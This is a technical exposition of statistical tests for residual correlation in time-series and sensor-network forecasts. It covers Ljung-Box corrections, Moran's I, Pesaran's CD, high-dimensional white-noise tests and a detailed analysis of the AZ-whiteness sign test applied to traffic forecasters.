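Fitting a model reduces the correlation in the residuals from the same data, even if the model is correct. Suppose the correct model predicts each reading by multiplying the previous one by a coefficient $\phi$, estimated by least squares. The lag-one autocorrelation of the residuals then has a variance of about $\phi^2/n$, instead of the $1/n$ that the usual 95% band assumes. For $\phi = 0.3$ and 500 residuals, the correct band is about ±0.026, but the usual one is ±0.088. An analyst who uses the usual band can therefore miss real dependence at this lag.

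When $Q$ covers many lags, estimating one coefficient lowers its expected value by about 1. The standard correction subtracts one degree of freedom for each autoregressive or moving-average coefficient, meaning each weight the model puts on a past reading or past error. If the 500 residuals above came from a model with one such coefficient, the critical value for three lags would be 6.0 instead of 7.8. With three coefficients, a three-lag test would have no degrees of freedom left, so *checkresiduals* always uses at least three more lags than the model has such coefficients.

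The correction is approximate. For the model with one coefficient, the expected reduction is $1-\phi^{2h}$. With three lags, this is almost exactly 1 for $\phi = 0.3$ but only 0.47 for $\phi = 0.9$. In the RStudio forum thread *ARIMA*, a forecasting textbook author explains that the book had wrongly included the model's constant in the number to subtract, while the original Ljung-Box paper leaves it out. The author adds that it isn't clear what number to subtract for other kinds of model.

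The degrees-of-freedom correction, which subtracts the number of fitted parameters from the number of lags, has no established equivalent for neural networks. It assumes a few parameters, each at its least-squares optimum, and a record long enough to estimate them all precisely. A neural network can have more weights than the training set has time steps, its training often stops before the optimum, and many different sets of weights give the same forecasts. Subtracting a hundred thousand weights from 20 lags would give negative degrees of freedom, while subtracting nothing would ignore that training has lowered the residual correlations by an unknown amount. The Breusch-Godfrey test doesn't solve this problem. For a nonlinear model, its second regression needs the derivative of the forecast with respect to every parameter, and ordinary regression breaks down when there are more parameters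 than residuals.

The usual solution is to test residuals from data not used in training. Training cannot have removed any correlation from these residuals, so the analyst compares $Q$ with the ordinary critical value for $h$ lags, without subtracting the number of fitted parameters from the degrees of freedom.

Held-out residuals have their own small bias, in the opposite direction, because the error in the estimated coefficient leaves them slightly correlated. In the model with one coefficient, this raises the expected value of $Q$ by the ratio of held-out readings to training readings, which is about 0.3 if 20% of the data is for testing and 70% for training. A large network can have a much bigger estimation error. A rejection caused by this error is correct, because a better forecast exists, but it may mean that the model needs more training data and not that its form leaves out a dependency.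 Picking the architecture whose test residuals look whitest, then reporting a whiteness test on the same residuals, has the same effect as fitting the model to them.

### False rejections from changing variance

The $1/n$ variance of a sample autocorrelation assumes that the residuals are independent and have a constant spread. Traffic residuals are small on an empty road and large in a jam, so they can be white and still fail the standard tests.

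Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 mile per hour for 90% of the time and 5 for the other 10%, in jams that last much longer than the lags under test. The mean square is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 25 = 3.4$. The mean of $r_t^2 r_{t-1}^2$ is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 625 = 63.4$. The variance of the lag-one autocorrelation is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{63.4}{3.4^2} \approx \frac{5.5}{n},$$

so the correct band is 2.3 times as wide as the usual one. A 5% test of one lag rejects about 40% of the time. Pooling makes things worse, because every term in the sum is too large: Ljung-Box rejects about 70% of the time with three lags and almost always with 20. Nearly all the variation comes from the products of residuals during jams, which are only a tenth of the record.

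Dalla, Giraitis and Phillips (2020), in *Robust Tests for White Noise and Cross-Correlation*, trace the warnings about this to papers from 1978 and 1984. One of them, by Stephen Taylor, proposed the correction on which they build. It takes the products $e_{tk} = (r_t - \bar r)(r_{t-k} - \bar r)$ and divides their sum by a measure of their own spread:

$$\tilde t_k = \frac{\sum_t e_{tk}}{\sqrt{\sum_t e_{tk}^2}}.$$

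Large products from a jam now increase both the numerator and the denominator. Dalla and colleagues prove that $\tilde t_k$ is approximately standard normal if the residuals are unpredictable in the mean, even when large errors tend to follow large errors or their spread drifts over time.

An analyst can test several lags together by adding up the squares of $\tilde t_k$, but this is valid only if values at different lags are uncorrelated. Otherwise the sum needs weights from an estimated correlation matrix, and with many lags the estimation errors distort the test. Dalla and colleagues therefore set to zero every off-diagonal entry that isn't significant at the 1% level. In financial data, they often found autocorrelation with the standard tests but not with the robust ones.

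Lagged cross-correlations have the same problem if the errors of two sensors grow at the same times, and autocorrelation within each sensor's residuals can also cause false alarms. Suppose two unrelated detectors each have residuals with an autocorrelation of 0.6 at lag one that decays geometrically. Their sample cross-correlation has a variance of about $2.1/n$, and the usual band gives a false alarm 18% of the time. The robust test allows autocorrelation in the earlier series but not in the later one. So before testing whether A's errors predict B's, an analyst should check that B's errors are not autocorrelated.

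### Moran's I

Moran's I, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1950, measures whether sensors that are close in a sensor graph have similar residuals at the same moment. For $N$ sensors with edge weights $w_{ij}$, let $z_i$ be sensor $i$'s residual minus the average over all sensors. Then

$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,z_i z_j}{\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

Luc Anselin's local form, from 1995, gives each sensor its own value:

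$$I_i = \frac{z_i \sum_j w_{ij} z_j}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j z_j^2}.$$

A sensor's local value is positive if its neighbours err in the same direction as it does and negative if they err in the opposite direction. The local values add up to $I$ times the total weight.

Consider four sensors in a line with residuals of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and a weight of 1 between adjacent sensors. The products of neighbours are 2, −1 and 2, which add up to 3. Each pair counts twice, once in each direction, so the weighted sum is 6 and so is the total weight. The squares add up to 10, so $I = (4/6)\times(6/10) = 0.4$. Swapping the two middle sensors reverses the sign:

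| Residuals along the line | Products of neighbours | Moran's I | Local values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2, −1, 2 | 0.40 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 |
| 2, −1, 1, −2 | −2, −1, −2 | −0.67 | −0.8, −1.2, −1.2, −0.8 |

If the residuals are arranged at random, the expected value of $I$ is $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.33 for four sensors and nearly zero for a large network. The usual test shuffles the residuals among the sensors many times and counts how often the shuffled value of $I$ is at least as high as the real one. The four residuals have 24 possible orders. None gives more than the observed 0.4, and two give exactly that, so the p-value is 0.083 and no arrangement of these residuals would be significant at 5%.

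Because the formula subtracts the average, $I$ isn't affected by an error that all sensors share. Adding 5 to each of the four residuals leaves it at 0.4. It also covers only one moment, so an analyst with a long record has to choose how to summarize that record. Averaging $I$ over many moments also picks up unavoidable shared shocks, such as a rain shower. Calculating $I$ once from each sensor's average residual picks up lasting errors that neighbours share.

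Bosch, Brandi and colleagues (October 2026) took the second approach in *Urban climate regressions require representative monitoring networks*, a study of Zurich. Their models are regressions, not forecasters, and estimate how much warmer or cooler a place is than the station average from features such as building volume, tree cover and distance to the lake. The data are readings taken at 23:00 on 78 hot days. They began with four official weather stations and added 39, 77 and finally 117 low-cost sensors. They compared a linear regression with two flexible models, a generalized additive model (which fits a curve for each feature) and a random forest (which averages many decision trees).

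With four stations the statistic carried no information. Each station had the other three as neighbours, and in that case $I$ equals −1/3 whatever the residuals are. With 39 added sensors it was near zero for all three models. After that, the linear regression moved away from the others:

| Low-cost sensors added | Linear regression | Flexible models |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 0.148 (p = 0.022) | Not significant |
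| 117 | 0.197 (p = 0.003) | 0.019 and −0.002 (p = 0.30 and 0.43) |

All three models used the same stations and features, so Bosch and colleagues attribute the difference to the linear form, which cannot follow a curved response to the features. The linear model's cross-validated error also rose, from 0.70 to 1.00 °C, while the flexible models stayed at about 0.69 °C. Neither measure had revealed the flaw when the network was small. More sensors also give the test more power, so some of the change in the p-values would have happened anyway.

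The low values for the flexible models are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers split the daily observations at random, so the training data usually included other days from the same station. Since a station's features don't change from day to day, a flexible model can learn its typical temperature from those days and leave almost no average residual. The two flexible models had almost the same errors but gave different maps of the city, with temperature ranges of 5.2 and 4.1 °C. Bosch and colleagues note that residual checks can't detect this kind of difference, because it arises where there are no stations.

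### Pesaran's cross-section dependence statistic

Moran's I needs a sensor graph, and a wrong graph can hide a real pattern. Pesaran (2004), in *General Diagnostic Tests for Cross Section Dependence in Panels*, proposed a test that needs none. Panels are economists' term for data on many units, such as firms or countries, over time. The statistic adds up the same-time correlations $\hat\rho_{ij}$ of all pairs and rescales the total:

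$$CD = \sqrt{\frac{2n}{N(N-1)}}\;\sum_{i<j}\hat\rho_{ij}.$$

Under the null hypothesis that the errors of different units are uncorrelated at the same moment, $CD$ is approximately standard normal. *Pesaran CD Test*, part of the documentation for the PanelBox software package, recommends the test as the default because it works with many units and few time points and doesn't require normal errors. The journal version, *General diagnostic tests for cross-sectional dependence in panels*, also covers units with a natural order, such as detectors along one road, with a variant that uses only pairs within a fixed number of places of each other.

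The six pairs of detectors in the invented table have same-time correlations of 0.86, 0.53, 0.20, 0.10, −0.07 and −0.33. These add up to 1.30, and with eight readings $CD$ is 1.50, inside the band of ±1.96. The correlation between A and C would be significant on its own, but the sum combines it with weaker correlations, and the negative ones offset the positive ones.

On a large network with a long record, the $CD$ test rejects even when the average correlation is tiny. The 207 Los Angeles detectors form 21,321 pairs, and with 6,850 time steps, an average correlation of 0.0002 is enough for a rejection. Shared shocks alone produce more than that, so a significant $CD$ is almost inevitable on such a network. A significant result is mainly useful as a warning that errors will not cancel out in network totals.

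### Every pair at every lag

The relation between detectors A and B shows up only when the test compares different sensors at different times. Multivariate portmanteau tests do this for all pairs at once. Let $\hat C_k$ be the table of lagged covariances between every sensor's residual and every sensor's residual $k$ steps earlier, and let $\hat C_0$ be the same-time table. Hosking (1980) used

$$Q_H = n^2\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{1}{n-k}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\hat C_k^{\top}\hat C_0^{-1}\hat C_k\hat C_0^{-1}\right).$$

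The two inverses rescale the residuals so that the sensors have equal variance and are uncorrelated at the same moment. The trace (tr), the sum of a table's diagonal entries, adds up the squares of all the lagged correlations between the rescaled series. With one sensor, this is almost the same as the Ljung-Box statistic. Li and McLeod (1981) replaced the weights $n^2/(n-k)$ with $n$ and added $N^2h(h+1)/(2n)$ to the total. Both versions bring the statistic's average closer to its theoretical value in short records, and *Improved multivariate portmanteau test* (2016) reports that they work about equally well.

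With $N$ sensors, each lag contributes $N^2$ correlations. For 207 sensors that is 42,849, made up of 207 autocorrelations and 42,642 lagged cross-correlations. Five lags give a chi-square distribution with 214,245 degrees of freedom, before any subtraction for fitted parameters. That subtraction is inexact, as it is for one series. *Center-outward Rank- and Sign-based VARMA Portmanteau Tests* (2022) notes that the textbook distribution isn't the correct limit even for Gaussian data.

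The more serious difficulty is having too few readings. $\hat C_0$ has no inverse if there are more sensors than readings, so the tests can't be computed. They become unreliable well before that point, because the chi-square approximation assumes far more readings than sensors. Li, Lam and colleagues (2018), in *On testing for high-dimensional white noise*, simulated 50 independent series over 100 time points. At a nominal level of 5%, both tests rejected about 0.1% of the time. A test that rejects white noise this rarely will also miss most real correlation. In simulations with 40 series and 100 time points, Chang and colleagues found that the power of such tests fell towards zero.

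*On high-dimensional sign tests* (2013) found that a multivariate Ljung-Box test rejects white noise far too often when there are many series, while the Li-McLeod test almost never rejects Gaussian data.

Li, Lam and colleagues found clear bias once the number of series exceeds about a tenth of the number of time points. Staying under that limit with 207 detectors takes about 2,070 readings, or just over a week of data. The METR-LA test set is long enough, but a single day of readings is too short. All 18,000 stations on California's freeways would need 180,000 readings, or 625 days, and traffic patterns would change in that time.

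### White-noise tests for many series

Newer tests drop the inverse of $\hat C_0$ and use critical values that remain valid when the number of series is close to or greater than the number of readings. They differ mainly in whether they add up the correlations or take the largest.

Li, Lam and colleagues add up the squared lagged covariances over $h$ lags to get a total $G$. For white noise the expected total is about $h(\mathrm{tr}\,\hat C_0)^2/n$, since every pair contributes a little by chance. They subtract this and divide by an estimate of the standard deviation:

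$$z = \frac{G - h\,(\mathrm{tr}\,\hat C_0)^2/n}{\dfrac{\sqrt{2h}}{n}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\hat C_0^2) - (\mathrm{tr}\,\hat C_0)^2/n\right]}.$$

The test rejects at the 5% level if $z$ exceeds 1.645. Its false alarm rate was reasonable in all the simulated combinations of series and time points. The proof assumes that the residuals are independent over time, so changing variance can still cause false rejections.

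*Testing for high-dimensional white noise using maximum cross-correlations* (Chang, Yao and Zhou, 2016) uses only the largest absolute correlation among all sensor pairs and lags. To find the critical value, the method multiplies the observed products of residuals by random normal weights, records the largest resulting total, and repeats this 2,000 times. The critical value is the one that 5% of those maxima exceed. The time needed to draw the weights depends on the number of readings, not the number of sensors. The method allows for far more sensors than readings, and for large errors that follow large errors. However, it assumes a stationary series, which rules out a spread that depends on the time of day.

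A related test by Ruey Tsay (described in *Modeling High-Dimensional Time Series*, 2018) replaces each residual with its rank in its own series before taking the maximum. A huge error during a traffic jam then counts only as the largest in its series, and the critical value comes from a formula. *Testing for high-dimensional white noise* (2022) reviews all three tests.

Whether to use a sum or a maximum depends on how the missed dependency is spread over the network. The table gives the approximate size of lag-one correlation that each kind of test would detect half the time among 207 sensors, assuming constant variance and no other correlation.

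| Missed dependency | Readings | Sum of squares | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor depends on one other | 288 (one day) | Cannot detect | 0.29 |
| One sensor depends on one other | 6,850 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Every sensor depends on one other | 288 (one day) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Every sensor depends on one other | 6,850 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The sum is better at finding a weak effect that appears everywhere, such as a forecaster that ignores upstream traffic. The maximum is much better at finding a single faulty link. Li, Lam and colleagues found their test more powerful than the maximum test in simulations, but they also prove that its power can stay below 100%, however long the record, if the dependency affects only a few directions in the data. Same-time correlation also weakens the sum. If every pair of sensors had a same-time correlation of 0.1, the spread of $G$ would triple,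 and the correlations in that column would have to be about 1.7 times as large.

All of these tests give a pair of detectors on the same road the same weight as a pair at opposite ends of the county. They also need a reading from every sensor at every time. Zambon and Alippi list this among the assumptions that make classical tests hard to apply to real networks, and their sign-based AZ-whiteness test can be used when readings are missing.

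## One test for space and time on a sensor graph

The AZ-whiteness test works with missing readings because it uses only pairs of residuals that a graph joins, so it doesn't require a complete table of sensor pairs. For each pair, it uses only the sign of the product of the two residuals.

In 1970 R. C. Geary proposed a test for a single series that counts how often consecutive residuals change sign. According to Zambon and Alippi, it performed about as well as the Durbin-Watson test in his comparisons. Detector D in the first invented table has two sign changes and five repeats among its seven consecutive pairs. Subtracting the changes from the repeats and dividing by $\sqrt{7}$ gives 1.13. If the signs were fair coin flips, this number would have mean 0 and variance 1. The AZ-whiteness test extends the count from one series to a whole network.

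### Building the statistic

1. Copy the sensor graph once for every time step, and give each copy of a sensor its residual at that time.
2. Join each sensor to itself at the next time step. The large graph now has spatial edges within a time step and temporal edges between successive steps.
3. On every edge, multiply the two residuals and keep the sign: +1 if both errors point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite ways.
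4. Multiply each sign by the weight of its edge and add up the results, giving a total $S_{sp}$ for the spatial edges and $S_{tm}$ for the temporal ones.
5. Divide by the standard deviation that the total would have if the residuals were independent.

With $W_{sp}$ and $W_{tm}$ for the sums of the squared weights, the statistic is

$$C_\lambda = \frac{\lambda S_{sp} + (1-\lambda) S_{tm}}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 W_{sp} + (1-\lambda)^2 W_{tm}}}.$$

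The analyst chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The test covers only the spatial edges when $\lambda$ is 1, only the temporal edges when it is 0, and both at the default of ½.

Most sensors have several neighbours but only one successor in time, so with equal weights the spatial edges would dominate the total. Zambon and Alippi therefore give every temporal edge the weight

$$w_{tm} = \sqrt{W_{sp}/|E_{tm}|},$$

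where $|E_{tm}|$ is the number of temporal edges. This makes $W_{tm}$ equal to $W_{sp}$, and the default statistic becomes the sum of the separate spatial and temporal statistics, divided by $\sqrt 2$. The combined test is therefore weaker than the temporal one if only the temporal edges show correlation. A temporal statistic of 2.7, for example, shrinks to 1.9 if the spatial statistic is zero.

Spatial weights should grow with the expected strength of the relation between two sensors, so raw distances are unsuitable because they grow as the expected relation weakens. If no suitable weights are available, Zambon and Alippi recommend setting all of them to 1. If the graph has an edge in each direction between two sensors, the test merges the two edges and adds their weights, since the product of two residuals is the same in either order.

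### A calculation by hand

Suppose three detectors X, Y and Z stand along a road. The edge X–Y has weight 1 and the edge Y–Z has weight 0.5. These are their residuals at three successive times:

| Time | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 08:05 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 08:10 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

X and Y err in the same direction every time, which adds 3 to the spatial total. Y and Z err in the same direction twice and in opposite directions once, which adds 0.5. The squared weights add up to $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25 = 3.75$, so the spatial statistic is $3.5/\sqrt{3.75} = 1.81$.

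Over time, X and Y each repeat their sign once and change it once, and Z changes it twice. The signs add up to −2 over six edges, so the temporal statistic is $-2/\sqrt 6 = -0.82$. The temporal weight, $\sqrt{3.75/6} = 0.79$, cancels out of this statistic and affects only the combined one, which is $(1.81 - 0.82)/\sqrt 2 = 0.70$. All three statistics lie inside the 5% band of ±1.96.

If Y's reading for 08:05 is missing, all four edges that touch it drop out of both the totals and the squared weights. The spatial statistic becomes $2/\sqrt{2.5} = 1.26$ and the temporal one $-2/\sqrt 4 = -1$. No new edge connects Y's readings at 08:00 and 08:10. Torch Spatiotemporal, a Python library for forecasting on sensor graphs, drops the edges using a mask that marks which readings are valid. The theory also allows edges to change over time, but the library's function accepts only a fixed graph.

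The work the test requires grows in proportion to the number of edges. On the METR-LA test set, with 207 detectors, at most 1,515 spatial edges and about 6,850 time steps, it needs fewer than 12 million products. Comparing every residual with every other would take about a trillion.

Restricting the test to linked pairs can also make it more powerful. If only the pairs on those 1,515 edges are correlated, testing all 21,321 pairs would add thousands of noise terms and shrink the expected statistic by a factor of 3.75. Zambon and Alippi found that the test also lost power in simulations when they replaced the graph with a fully connected one. The gain depends on the graph including the correlated pairs.

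### The limit theorem and its proof

The theorem behind the test states that $C_\lambda$ approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of edges grows. It has three assumptions:

- The residuals are mutually independent and never exactly zero.
- Each residual is equally likely to be positive or negative.
- The weights are positive and bounded, and their squares add up to a total that grows without limit.

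Nothing else about the distribution matters, and it may differ between sensors and times. This is an advantage over Ljung-Box, which rejected white residuals about 70% of the time or more in the earlier example of long traffic jams. For residuals that are single numbers, the statistic depends only on their signs. Changes in the size of the errors therefore don't affect the false alarm rate, as long as the signs remain independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

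Zambon and Alippi defined the null hypothesis as independence in the first version of their paper, from April 2022. In the published version, they changed it to a lack of correlation, although the theorem still assumes independence. Uncorrelated residuals can have correlated signs, as the squared-error forecaster's residuals did in the example of light and heavy traffic, and the test can then reject the null hypothesis even though the residuals are uncorrelated.

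The proof has a gap. It treats the signs on all edges as mutually independent and applies a central limit theorem for independent terms. But the supporting lemma in the detailed proof establishes independence only for pairs of edges, which does not imply mutual independence.

A triangle of three sensors is enough to show this. If the signs of the residuals are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the product of the three edge signs is

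$$(s_1 s_2)(s_2 s_3)(s_1 s_3) = s_1^2 s_2^2 s_3^2 = 1.$$

Any two edge signs are independent, but together they determine the third. The sum of the three signs is therefore 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Three independent signs could also add up to 1 or −3. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 3, so the test divides by the right standard deviation, but their distributions have different shapes.

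Even in a sensor graph without triangles, two linked sensors at two successive times form a square loop, whose four edge signs also multiply to +1. Any test that combines space and time therefore has dependent signs. The temporal edges alone contain no loops, so their signs are independent and the number of sign changes has an exact binomial distribution.

The theorem's conclusion still holds for long records. Under the null hypothesis, the spatial totals at different times are independent, so the central limit theorem applies to those totals instead of to single edges. Including the temporal edges requires a more general result.

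In *Universal Limit Theorems in Graph Coloring Problems With Connections to Extremal Combinatorics*, Bhattacharya, Diaconis and Mukherjee (2013) colour the nodes of a graph at random and count the edges whose two ends match. With two equally likely colours, one for positive residuals and one for negative, twice this count minus the number of edges equals the sum of the edge signs. They prove that the count is asymptotically normal if and only if the number of four-edge loops becomes negligible relative to the square of the number of edges.

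On a fixed sensor graph, the numbers of loops and edges both grow in proportion to the length of the record, so the ratio of loops to squared edges falls towards zero. On the METR-LA test set, the ratio would be about 0.00007 even if all 207 detectors were linked to each other. For a single snapshot, the ratio also falls towards zero as the network grows, provided the number of neighbours per sensor stays bounded.

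The colouring result assumes equal weights. For unequal weights, Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a theorem by Nourdin and others that a weighted sum of edge signs is asymptotically normal if and only if the average fourth power of the standardized sum approaches 3, its value for a normal distribution. If the graph and weights are fixed, this average also approaches 3 as the record grows.

### One snapshot of a fully connected graph

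The normal limit fails if an analyst tests a single moment and links every sensor to every other. Let $S$ be the sum of the signs of all $N$ residuals. The edge signs then add up to $(S^2 - N)/2$ over $N(N-1)/2$ edges, so with equal weights the statistic is

$$C = \frac{S^2 - N}{\sqrt{2N(N-1)}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{Z^2 - 1}{\sqrt 2},$$

where $Z$ is standard normal. This is a shifted and rescaled chi-square variable. Athreya, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Third and Fourth Moment Phenomena for Monochromatic Edges*, cite the same limit as the reason why normality cannot hold in general for dense graphs with equally likely colours.

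The actual false alarm rate then depends on the chosen level in an awkward way:

| Nominal false alarm rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% |

The error is barely noticeable at the 5% level, which Zambon and Alippi used in their simulations, so good false alarm rates there would not have revealed it.

The statistic also cannot fall much below −0.71, so it can never detect negative correlation. Subtracting the snapshot's median makes half of the residuals positive and half negative, so $S$ is zero and the statistic is about −0.71 whatever the data. The distortion shrinks as the record gets longer. The skewness of the fully connected spatial statistic is 2.8 for one snapshot and 0.28 for 100.

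### The zero-median condition

If residuals are more often positive than negative, linked residuals will have the same sign more than half the time, even when they are independent. For example, if each is positive with probability 0.55, two independent residuals have the same sign with probability $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$, and the average edge sign is 0.01 instead of zero. On the METR-LA test set, with 1,515 equally weighted spatial edges at each time step, even this small average would raise the spatial statistic to about 32.

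The bias also widens the distribution, because the signs of edges that share a sensor become correlated. The variance would be 26% larger if every sensor had 14 neighbours, according to the formula of Athreya and colleagues. This matters far less than the shift of 32.

Subtracting the median before the test, as mentioned earlier, does not change the correlation between residuals. Torch Spatiotemporal offers this as an option, switched off by default. The code subtracts one median for all sensors and times together, but the theorem assumes a zero median for each sensor. If half of the detectors err upwards 55% of the time and the other half err downwards 55% of the time, the overall median is close to zero and subtracting it changes almost nothing. The average temporal sign is still 0.01, and the expected temporal statistic on the METR-LA test set is 12. This lasting bias is a defect in a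 forecaster trained on absolute error, but it is not autocorrelation. Subtracting each sensor's median would remove it.

Residuals are harder to centre when forecasts cover several steps ahead. Each residual is then a list of errors, and the test multiplies the matching entries of two residuals, adds the products and takes the sign of the total. The zero-median condition now applies to every weighted combination of the entries, not just to each entry. Zambon and Alippi give an example in which each entry is uniform between −4 and 0 half of the time and uniform between 0 and 1 the other half. Each of two such entries has a median of zero. But if they are independent, their sum is positive only 31% of the time, and no shift of the two entries can give every weighted combination a median of zero.

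Their alternative is to run one test for each entry. By default, the library adds up the statistics and divides by the square root of their number, which is correct only if the tests are independent. But errors at neighbouring horizons are usually similar. In the extreme case, where 12 tests always give the same value, the combined statistic has a standard deviation of 3.5 and falls outside ±1.96 in 57% of cases with white residuals. It is safer to read the tests separately and correct for their number.

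### The price of using signs

A sign contains less information than a number. For two Gaussian residuals with median zero and correlation $\rho$, the average sign of their product is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho,$$

which is about $0.64\rho$ for small correlations. With $m$ pairs, the sign statistic is therefore around $0.64\rho\sqrt m$, while the ordinary correlation gives $\rho\sqrt m$. To reach the same value, the sign test needs $(\pi/2)^2$, or about 2.5, times as many pairs.

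For a correlation of 0.2 and 400 pairs, the ordinary test has a power of about 98% and the sign test about 73%. The sign test needs nearly 1,000 pairs to reach 98%. The same loss appears in Detector D's very small sample, where the signs give a statistic of 1.13 and the autocorrelation of 0.60 gives 1.70. A network with millions of edges easily has enough pairs to make up for the lost power, but a single sensor over one day often doesn't.

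The comparison changes if the size of the errors varies. In the earlier example, errors during long jams are five times as large as usual. If the autocorrelation is the same during jams as at other times, an ordinary correlation with the correct band needs more than twice as many readings as the sign test, because a few jams dominate the correlation's value.

This advantage disappears if the missed dependency exists only in the jams. Suppose the autocorrelation is 0.5 in jams and zero otherwise. The signs then agree more often than chance in only a tenth of the record, so the average sign is 0.033, and 1,000 readings give an expected statistic of about 1. The robust test of Dalla and colleagues gives about 4 on the same data. The sign test counts every pair equally, apart from its weight, even though most of the forecasts' squared error comes from the jams.

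### Simulations with known correlation

Zambon and Alippi checked the test on artificial residuals from a small network. They drew independent noise and made each node's residual the sum of three terms: its current noise, a multiple of its previous noise, and a multiple of its neighbours' current noise. Setting both multipliers to zero produces white residuals.

They tried six noise distributions, each shifted to have a median of zero: a Gaussian, two skewed chi-square distributions and three mixtures, including one with two peaks. For every combination of distribution, record length and correlation strength, they generated 1,000 records and ran the test at the 5% level.

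With white residuals, the test rejected about 5% of the records for all six distributions. This check is fairly precise, since an estimate from 1,000 records has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for the 100 records per setting used in the first version. Power rose with the strength of the correlation and the length of the record, as expected. These simulations show that the test finds correlation along the edges of the graph, but not that a better forecast exists, since no forecaster could have anticipated the noise that neighbours share at the same moment.

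### Forecasters on simulated and real networks

Zambon and Alippi then applied the test to forecasters trained on three datasets, GPVAR, PEMS-BAY and METR-LA. GPVAR is a simulated network of 30 sensors over 30,000 time steps. Each reading depends on Gaussian noise and the last two readings from that sensor and from sensors up to two edges away. PEMS-BAY contains 52,128 readings from each of 325 traffic detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area.

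All models predict one step ahead from the last 12 readings. Graph WaveNet, Gated Graph Network (GatedGN) and DCRNN, the diffusion convolutional recurrent network of Li and colleagues, exchange information between sensors through a graph. The baseline, FCRNN, feeds all sensors' readings into one recurrent network without using the graph. For GPVAR, the comparison also includes the optimal predictor, which uses the equation that generated the data.

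| Dataset | Model | MAE | Time statistic | Space statistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPVAR | Optimal predictor | 0.319 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPVAR | FCRNN | 0.385 | 8.9 | −1.8 | 5.0 |
| GPVAR | Graph WaveNet | 0.324 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| GPVAR | GatedGN | 0.321 | 2.7 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| GPVAR | DCRNN | 0.328 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| PEMS-BAY | FCRNN | 2.016 | 1035.1 | 531.0 | 1107.4 |
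| PEMS-BAY | Graph WaveNet | 0.841 | 7.1 | 590.7 | 422.7 |
| PEMS-BAY | GatedGN | 0.838 | 25.2 | 617.7 | 454.6 |
| PEMS-BAY | DCRNN | 0.845 | 14.2 | 598.1 | 433.0 |
| METR-LA | FCRNN | 2.842 | 238.5 | 348.8 | 415.3 |
| METR-LA | Graph WaveNet | 2.115 | −6.5 | 236.5 | 162.6 |
| METR-LA | GatedGN | 2.151 | 2.2 | 280.7 | 200.1 |
| METR-LA | DCRNN | 2.141 | 6.7 | 244.1 | 177.4 |

The test gives the expected results on GPVAR. The optimal predictor passes, and so do Graph WaveNet and DCRNN, whose errors are close to the minimum. FCRNN fails, with an MAE 21% above the optimum.

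The result for GatedGN is less clear. Its temporal test rejects whiteness with a p-value of 0.006, but the slightly negative spatial statistic lowers the combined statistic to 1.3, with a p-value of 0.172. Zambon and Alippi count its training as successful. If all three graph models had white residuals, at least one of their six spatial and temporal tests would still give a p-value as low as 0.006 about 4% of the time. In the first version of the paper, subtracting the median raised the temporal p-value from 0.005 to 0.015, across the paper's cut-off of 0.01. Even if the correlation is real, it is tiny. If the statistic covers the 6,000 time steps of the test set, the average temporal sign is 0.006, and a correction based on the last residual would reduce the error variance by about 0.01%.

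Correlated residuals show that a forecast can be improved, but a weak correlation does not mean the forecast is nearly optimal. For example, FCRNN's temporal statistic of 8.9 corresponds to an average sign of only 0.02, or a correlation of about 0.03 for Gaussian residuals. A correction based on this correlation would remove about 0.1% of the error variance, although much better forecasts exist.

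Every model fails the combined test on the two traffic datasets. Zambon and Alippi conclude that the residuals contain information that a model could in principle still learn. They add that the three graph models leave less correlation over time than between sensors. They repeated the tests after subtracting the median and got nearly identical results, so an overall bias is not the cause.

For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the temporal result is highly significant, but the effect is very small. The test set has about 3.4 million temporal edges, so the temporal statistic can be at most $\sqrt{3{,}400{,}000}$, or about 1,840. If the reported value covers this set, the average sign is $7.1/1840 = 0.004$. Consecutive residuals would then have the same sign 50.2% of the time, compared with 78% for FCRNN. For Gaussian residuals, this implies an autocorrelation of 0.006, and correcting for it would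 remove about 0.004% of the variance. A small lasting bias could also explain the result. If 53% of each detector's residuals had one sign, which could differ between detectors, the temporal statistic would be about 7 without any autocorrelation.

The spatial statistic of 590.7 is much larger, partly because there are more spatial edges, and the same average sign produces a bigger statistic when there are more edges. If the Bay Area graph has about seven edges per detector, like the one for Los Angeles, the largest possible spatial statistic with equal weights is about 5,000. The average spatial sign is then about 0.12, so linked detectors err in the same direction about 56% of the time. With unequal weights the average would be somewhat higher. Zambon and Alippi later divided the statistic by its largest possible value to get a correlation score that can be compared across regions of different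 size.

An average sign of 0.12 is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion by itself. It measures agreement between residuals at the same moment, and even the best forecaster leaves some of that agreement. The spatial statistic also doesn't track the models' accuracy. On PEMS-BAY, FCRNN has the lowest statistic although its MAE is more than twice that of the graph models, and GatedGN has the highest although its MAE is the lowest. To find out whether Graph WaveNet misses something it could have learned, an analyst would have to compare each detector's residual with its neighbours' earlier residuals, but the default graph has no edges for those pairs.

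## Finding which sensors and which hours are affected

Every forecaster failed the combined test on both traffic datasets, but a rejection for the whole network does little to help a modeller fix the problem. The correlation among the 1.4 million residuals in the METR-LA test set could come from a few detectors that the model describes badly or from a few nights when the data feed broke down, and these problems need different fixes.

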